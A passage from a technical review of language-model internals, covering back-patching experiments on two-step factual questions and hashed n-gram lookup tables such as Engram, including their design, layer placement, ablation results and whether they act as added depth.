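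Biran and colleagues tested this by *back-patching*. They took a state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the model continue from there. The model then correctly answered 32 to 66% of the questions it had failed despite knowing both facts separately. But they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be due to the number of attempts. Back-patching also gives the model both extra layers of processing and access to knowledge stored in early layers. Sending states back only to the middle layers, with the pair of layers fixed in advance, would help separate these explanations.

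The timing evidence is also mixed. If models fail because the intermediate name emerges too late, it should appear in later layers on failed questions. In Llama 3 8B, it appeared at layer 11.9 on failed questions and layer 8.9 on correctly answered ones. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions.

The two-step questions that models answer correctly are a problem for the strong form of the input description. The model finds Lennon's spouse without receiving "Lennon" as input, so some layers after the usual boundary must be able to supply the fact. It could come from the deeper routes that Hochman and colleagues found, or from the attention heads that map names to answers. An analyst can still treat facts about the names in a prompt as part of the input, but the explanation for two-step questions must also include a lookup in later layers.

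## Models with built-in lookup tables for short phrases

If early layers mostly rebuild a fixed table of words and phrases, a model that starts with such a table should be able to use those layers for something else. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this with Engram, a module that looks up a stored vector for the last two or three tokens and adds it to the residual stream. They point out that an ordinary model needs several layers to recognize "Diana, Princess of Wales". They argue that a lookup could free those layers, so that the rest of the network works as if it were deeper.

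### How Engram works

At the last token of "unhappiness", the module does the following:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space, so "Apple" and "apple" get the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens ("h", "appiness") and the last three ("un", "h", "appiness").
3. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each sequence into a row number. The table has far fewer rows than there are sequences, so unrelated ones sometimes share a row. To limit the damage, the module uses eight hashes for each length, each with its own table, and joins the 16 rows it finds into one vector $e_t$.
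4. It computes a gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1.
5. It adds $\alpha_t W_V e_t$ to the residual stream before the layer's attention block, together with a short convolution that mixes in the same quantity from a few earlier positions.

The formula for the gate is

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $h_t$ is the current residual stream, $d$ is its width, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard length, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate is 0.5 if the two vectors are orthogonal and approaches 0 if they point in opposite directions.

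The vector $W_V e_t$ depends only on the last three tokens, so the part of Engram before the gate and the convolution is a window boundary with $k = 3$ built into the model.

### What the table adds at equal size

Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion parameters each and the same training data. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. The Engram model has 55 selectable experts per layer instead of the baseline's 72, which leaves room for 5.7 billion parameters of lookup tables. Its loss was 1.622, against 1.634 for the baseline.

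The table improved reasoning more than factual recall, although one would expect a store of facts to help recall most. The score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, rose from 50.9 to 55.9. The score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and the score on PopQA, which asks about mostly obscure people and things, rose from 19.2 to 19.4. This pattern fits the idea that the table frees layers for other work.

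However, the reasoning gain may not be general. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, describes a similar experiment that replaced some experts with tables while keeping the number of parameters fixed. The best mix lowered the loss from 1.202 to 1.197, but the benchmarks showed no clear improvement. The BBH score was 65.7 without tables and between 65.4 and 65.6 with them.

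### Where the table helps most

If the table replaces work that early layers would otherwise do, it should help most near the start of the network. To check this, Cheng and colleagues put 1.6 billion parameters of tables into a single module and tried it at each layer of a smaller, 12-layer model. The second layer (layer 2 in their numbering, layer 1 in ours) worked best, with a loss of 1.770. The loss was higher at the first layer, and after the second layer it rose with depth.

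Without Engram the loss was 1.808, but that model also had 1.6 billion fewer parameters, so some of the difference in loss between the two models is due to size. In a comparison of equal-sized models with about 10 billion parameters, the best mix of experts and lookup tables lowered the loss by 0.014.

The paper attributes the advantage of layer 2 over layer 1 to the gate. Before the first attention block, the residual stream at "appiness" contains nothing about the earlier text, so the gate can't weight the retrieved vector by how well it fits the context. One round of attention seems to provide enough context for this.

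Two later sweeps, one in the Qwen report and one in *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave conflicting results about depth. *FactorEngram* stores each phrase as a combination of shared vectors, each with its own gate.

| Source | Best place for a single module (source's numbering) | Other places |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Layer 2 of 12 | Worse at layer 1 and increasingly worse after layer 2 |
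| *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* | Layers 1, 2 and 25, with a loss of 1.541 at each | 1.543 or 1.544 at layers 3, 4, 10 and 15 |
| Yang and colleagues | Layer 12 of 24 | Results generally improve from the earliest layers toward the middle |

The Qwen result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a table relieves the early layers of work. A table at layer 25 lowered the loss from 1.585 by exactly as much as one at layer 2, although 24 layers had already processed the text without it. It seems more likely that much of the gain comes from the extra stored information, wherever it enters, than that the model did not join words until layer 25. The benchmark average is slightly higher with the table at layer 2 (47.9) than at layer 25 (47.4), but it varies irregularly among the other layers.

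Yang and colleagues chose layer 12 largely for its results on long-context retrieval, and their models have at most a billion parameters. Their sweep is therefore weaker evidence about the loss of a large model.

### Tables in released models

Two large models released in 2026 have built-in lookup tables for short phrases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 40 layers, with 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in Engram tables, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, plus 51 billion in n-gram tables (an n-gram is a sequence of $n$ tokens).

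Designers chose the layers for these lookup tables partly for engineering reasons, so the placement is weak evidence about where models do their early processing. According to DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company put one module at layer 1 and one at layer 14, counting from 0, to balance memory use across the hardware during training. The Qwen team put its single module at layer 1 (layer 2 in its own numbering) so that the computer can fetch the table rows from slower memory while layer 0 runs.

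The two models in *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) learned to make almost no use of their hashed tables for two- and three-token sequences. During training, the gates on the tables closed almost completely, to averages between 0.0001 and 0.0031. Deleting the larger model's 1.77 billion table parameters changed its loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suggests two reasons. The first layers of these models use Mamba-2, a recurrent alternative to attention that includes a convolution over the last four tokens, so the model may already have combined the fragments before the table's output arrived. The tables were also small for the amount of training text, so many sequences shared rows.

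The first reason would support the view that the table and the early layers do the same job. But most layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also contain short convolutions, and the Qwen team found that the table's placement mattered little, to about the same degree with those layers as with full attention. Convolutions alone therefore don't seem to make a table useless. Vollmer's gate also had a learned constant that could close it for all inputs at once, and an error in the training code prevented the planned optimizer from running. Training the same model with larger tables, and then without the convolutions, would separate these explanations.

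### Does the table work like added depth?

The main evidence for added depth is a comparison of hidden states. Cheng and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same pattern of similarities. Let $X$ hold the states of one layer, with one row for each example, and let $Y$ hold the states of another layer, possibly in another model, for the same examples. Then

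$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad K = XX^{\top},\quad L = YY^{\top}$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of two examples' states. HSIC works like a covariance between the two tables of dot products, and dividing by the square root scales the result to at most 1. CKA is high if examples that are close together in $X$ are also close together in $Y$. This can hold even if the two layers use entirely different directions, so CKA is suitable for comparing two models.

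For each layer of the Engram model, the Engram paper averages the layer numbers of the five most similar baseline layers, weighted by similarity. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model corresponds to about layer 12 of the baseline (layers 4 and 11 in the numbering used here). The paper concludes that Engram is "functionally equivalent to increasing the model's effective depth".

Similar states can come from different computations, though, and CKA can be high even when much of the content differs. Suppose two layers share one direction in which the states vary ten times as much as in a second direction, and the second directions are unrelated. CKA is then

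$$\frac{100^2}{100^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.9999$$

The examples also favor Engram, because all the states come from the last tokens of names, where a phrase table should help most. The seven-layer shift may be much smaller at a comma or an ordinary verb.

Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) report a similar shift in *Memory Grafting*, but it has a simpler explanation. They filled a table with hidden states from a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and trained a small model to use it. The small model's shallow layers then resembled the larger model's deep layers more than the shallow layers of models without these states did. The researchers take this as a sign that the small model performs similar functions earlier. But the module applies a learned projection to the larger model's vectors and adds the result to the residual stream, so some resemblance would appear even if no layer did anything new.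 Similarly, an Engram row that identifies a name makes the state at layer 5 look like that of a model whose layers have identified the name.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the logit lens and found that early layers of the Engram models make predictions closer to the final ones. Added depth could explain this, but so could the lookup table alone. The table is indexed by the last three tokens, so it can learn directly which token tends to follow them, such as "Way" after "the Milky".

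One could test this directly by training baselines with more layers, or Engram models with fewer, and seeing which match. The Engram model reached the baseline's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, which is 8% fewer, but nobody has compared that improvement with the gain from seven extra layers.

Another claimed benefit is that attention can concentrate on distant tokens because it no longer has to handle nearby ones. When several facts were hidden in a long text, the Engram model found 97.0% of them, compared with 84.2% for a baseline with equal pre-training loss. When Yang and colleagues reproduced Engram in a model with 340 million parameters, the score on the easiest of three such retrieval tests rose from 44.2% to 69.8%, but scores on the other two fell from 47.7% to 37.6% and from 22.1% to 15.0%. So the effect on long texts isn't reliable, at least in small models.

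### Switching the tables off

Cheng and colleagues tested what the trained model uses the tables for by setting the module's output to zero and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model kept between 29% and 44% of its original score on factual tests, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA. On reading tests, where the answer is in the text, it kept between 81% and 93%, with the highest figure on C3, a Chinese reading test. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tables are the model's primary store of facts.

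Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, found much the same in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Zeroing its tables lowered the PopQA score from about 52 to about 16. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

The contrast between facts and reading is too large to be explained by how the tests are scored. C3 is multiple-choice, so a model can get some answers right by guessing. If guessing gives 25%, the model still keeps about 88% of its above-chance score.

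Switching off the tables can overstate how much the model needs them because, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, it never trained with them off. The baseline, a model of the same size without tables, scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, close to the Engram model's 50.7. If the Engram model keeps 29% of its performance when its tables are switched off, its score falls to about 15. Most of the facts it loses are therefore ones that a model of the same size can store in its experts. The drop shows that this model came to rely on its tables to store facts, or for something it needs to reach them, but not that facts have to be stored in tables.

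If the lookup tables have taken over joining fragments into names, a model with its tables turned off may fail to recognize a name and so fail to recall facts about it, no matter where it stores those facts. Scores on reading tests would drop less, because the model can copy a name from the passage one token at a time. Asking the model to repeat names with the tables off would test this.

### Why the table is not a clean boundary

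Treating the table's rows as input would let an analyst explain only what comes after them. The rows are suitable for this because the hash depends only on the last few tokens, but what reaches the residual stream is harder to treat as input.

Chen and colleagues measured how much the gate varies for the same row in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model has four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate, and they summed the squares of the four gates. For the row that the later module reads at "a good", the sum was 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" but 0.0008 in a sentence containing "there is a good and clear". The square root of this sum, which gives the overall size of the gates, was about 7.5 times as large in the first case.

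That pair is extreme. On passages from a reading test, the sum for a typical row at the 90th percentile of its uses was 2.0 times the sum at the 10th in the early module and 4.3 times in the later one. This means the gates were about 1.4 and 2.1 times as large. The early module is closer to a fixed table, as one would expect if the stream that controls its gate contains less context.

The gate also varies widely between kinds of text. In "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", it was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three fragments of "Pianoplayers". Across 4,000 such questions, rows that were common in a sample of ordinary text made up 32% of the early module's two-token lookups but only 3.8% of those lookups' estimated effect on the stream. The table seems to matter most for rare names, and an account based on its rows would leave most of the vector at a common word unexplained.

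The convolution widens the window further. In the original design, it combines the vector at the current position with those 3, 6 and 9 tokens back. The vector at each position depends on three tokens, so the module's output depends on the last 12 tokens even with every gate held fixed. DeepSeek dropped the convolution in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because its benefit didn't justify the complexity, but Qwen kept it.

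The larger Engram model in the original study has a second module at layer 15 of 30, in its numbering. If a table only supplied finished words, one module near the start should be enough. Cheng and colleagues argue that a later gate can draw on more context, and in their 12-layer model, splitting the same memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss from 1.770 to 1.768. The Qwen team found no consistent benefit from a second module. In models that have one, though, new information about the last few tokens enters halfway through the network, so no single early layer marks the end of the input.

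### What other designs put in the table

Some designs index the table by a single token. Yang and colleagues describe the per-layer embeddings of Google's Gemma 3n, which give each token a separate stored vector for every layer, with a gate that depends on the hidden state. MemoryLLM also uses one-token tables, but Gemma 3n's supplement the MLPs rather than replacing their input. LongCat-Flash-Lite instead adds n-gram vectors to the raw embeddings before the first layer.

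It's unclear whether single tokens belong in an Engram table. In *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026), a table for single tokens alone didn't help, while a table for longer sequences did, even when one model learned it and a smaller model reused it. But in FactorEngram, removing single tokens made every result worse. The reuse matters for where to draw the input boundary because it suggests that the rows contain information that isn't tied to one model's internal format.

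Memory Grafting gives stronger evidence of this kind. It ran the larger model on each of three million frequent sequences of two to four tokens, each on its own, and stored the model's state at the last token. The small model looks up the longest sequence that matches exactly, and uses an ordinary Engram table if none does. With 2.8 billion trainable parameters, it averaged 53.9% on nine benchmarks, compared with 52.4% for Engram and 52.0% for the model without a table.

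The best states came from around layer 6 of the larger model, and states from deeper layers could raise the loss. States from early layers also worked best as input in the substitution tests on Llama 2 7B, but here a different model uses them and the task is predicting ordinary text. The larger model's knowledge probably accounts for part of the gain, but it doesn't explain why early states work better than deep ones, which should contain at least as many facts. Each row of this table belongs to exactly one phrase, so an analyst can list the phrases, which is impossible for the lookup that an ordinary model's MLPs perform.

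*NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler module, which averages the raw embeddings of the last few tokens and adds the result to the streams of already trained models wherever it points in a similar direction to the hidden state. The module needs no training and stores no phrases, so its average of "Michael" and "Jordan" contains nothing about the combination. Yet average scores on ten benchmarks rose by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six models. PopQA scores rose by at most 0.3 points, which makes sense if the module adds no facts. Some of the gain from an n-gram module may therefore come from giving later layers the recent tokens' embeddings again. Testing an Engram table with random or shuffled rows would show how much.

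*Lngram* (2026) moves furthest from a fixed table. It turns hidden states into discrete symbols and uses sequences of these symbols, instead of tokens, to find the row. Even the choice of row therefore depends on context beyond the last few tokens.

### Whether detokenization changes

No published study appears to have measured whether detokenization moves or shrinks in models with these tables. For comparison, detokenization takes place mainly in the first 6 to 30% of the layers in the twelve ordinary models that Busigin and Pinter examined.

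Their method would need to use words that the tokenizer really splits, because the rows for artificial splits such as "po" and "or" would mostly reflect training on other sequences. Words that are really split have properly trained rows, and the repetition test could show at which layer their vectors are complete, both in an Engram model and in its matched baseline. If the table joins the tokens, words of two or three tokens should be complete soon after the first Engram module, while words of five tokens should still take several more layers. If the model uses the table only for facts, the two models should complete words of every length at about the same depth.
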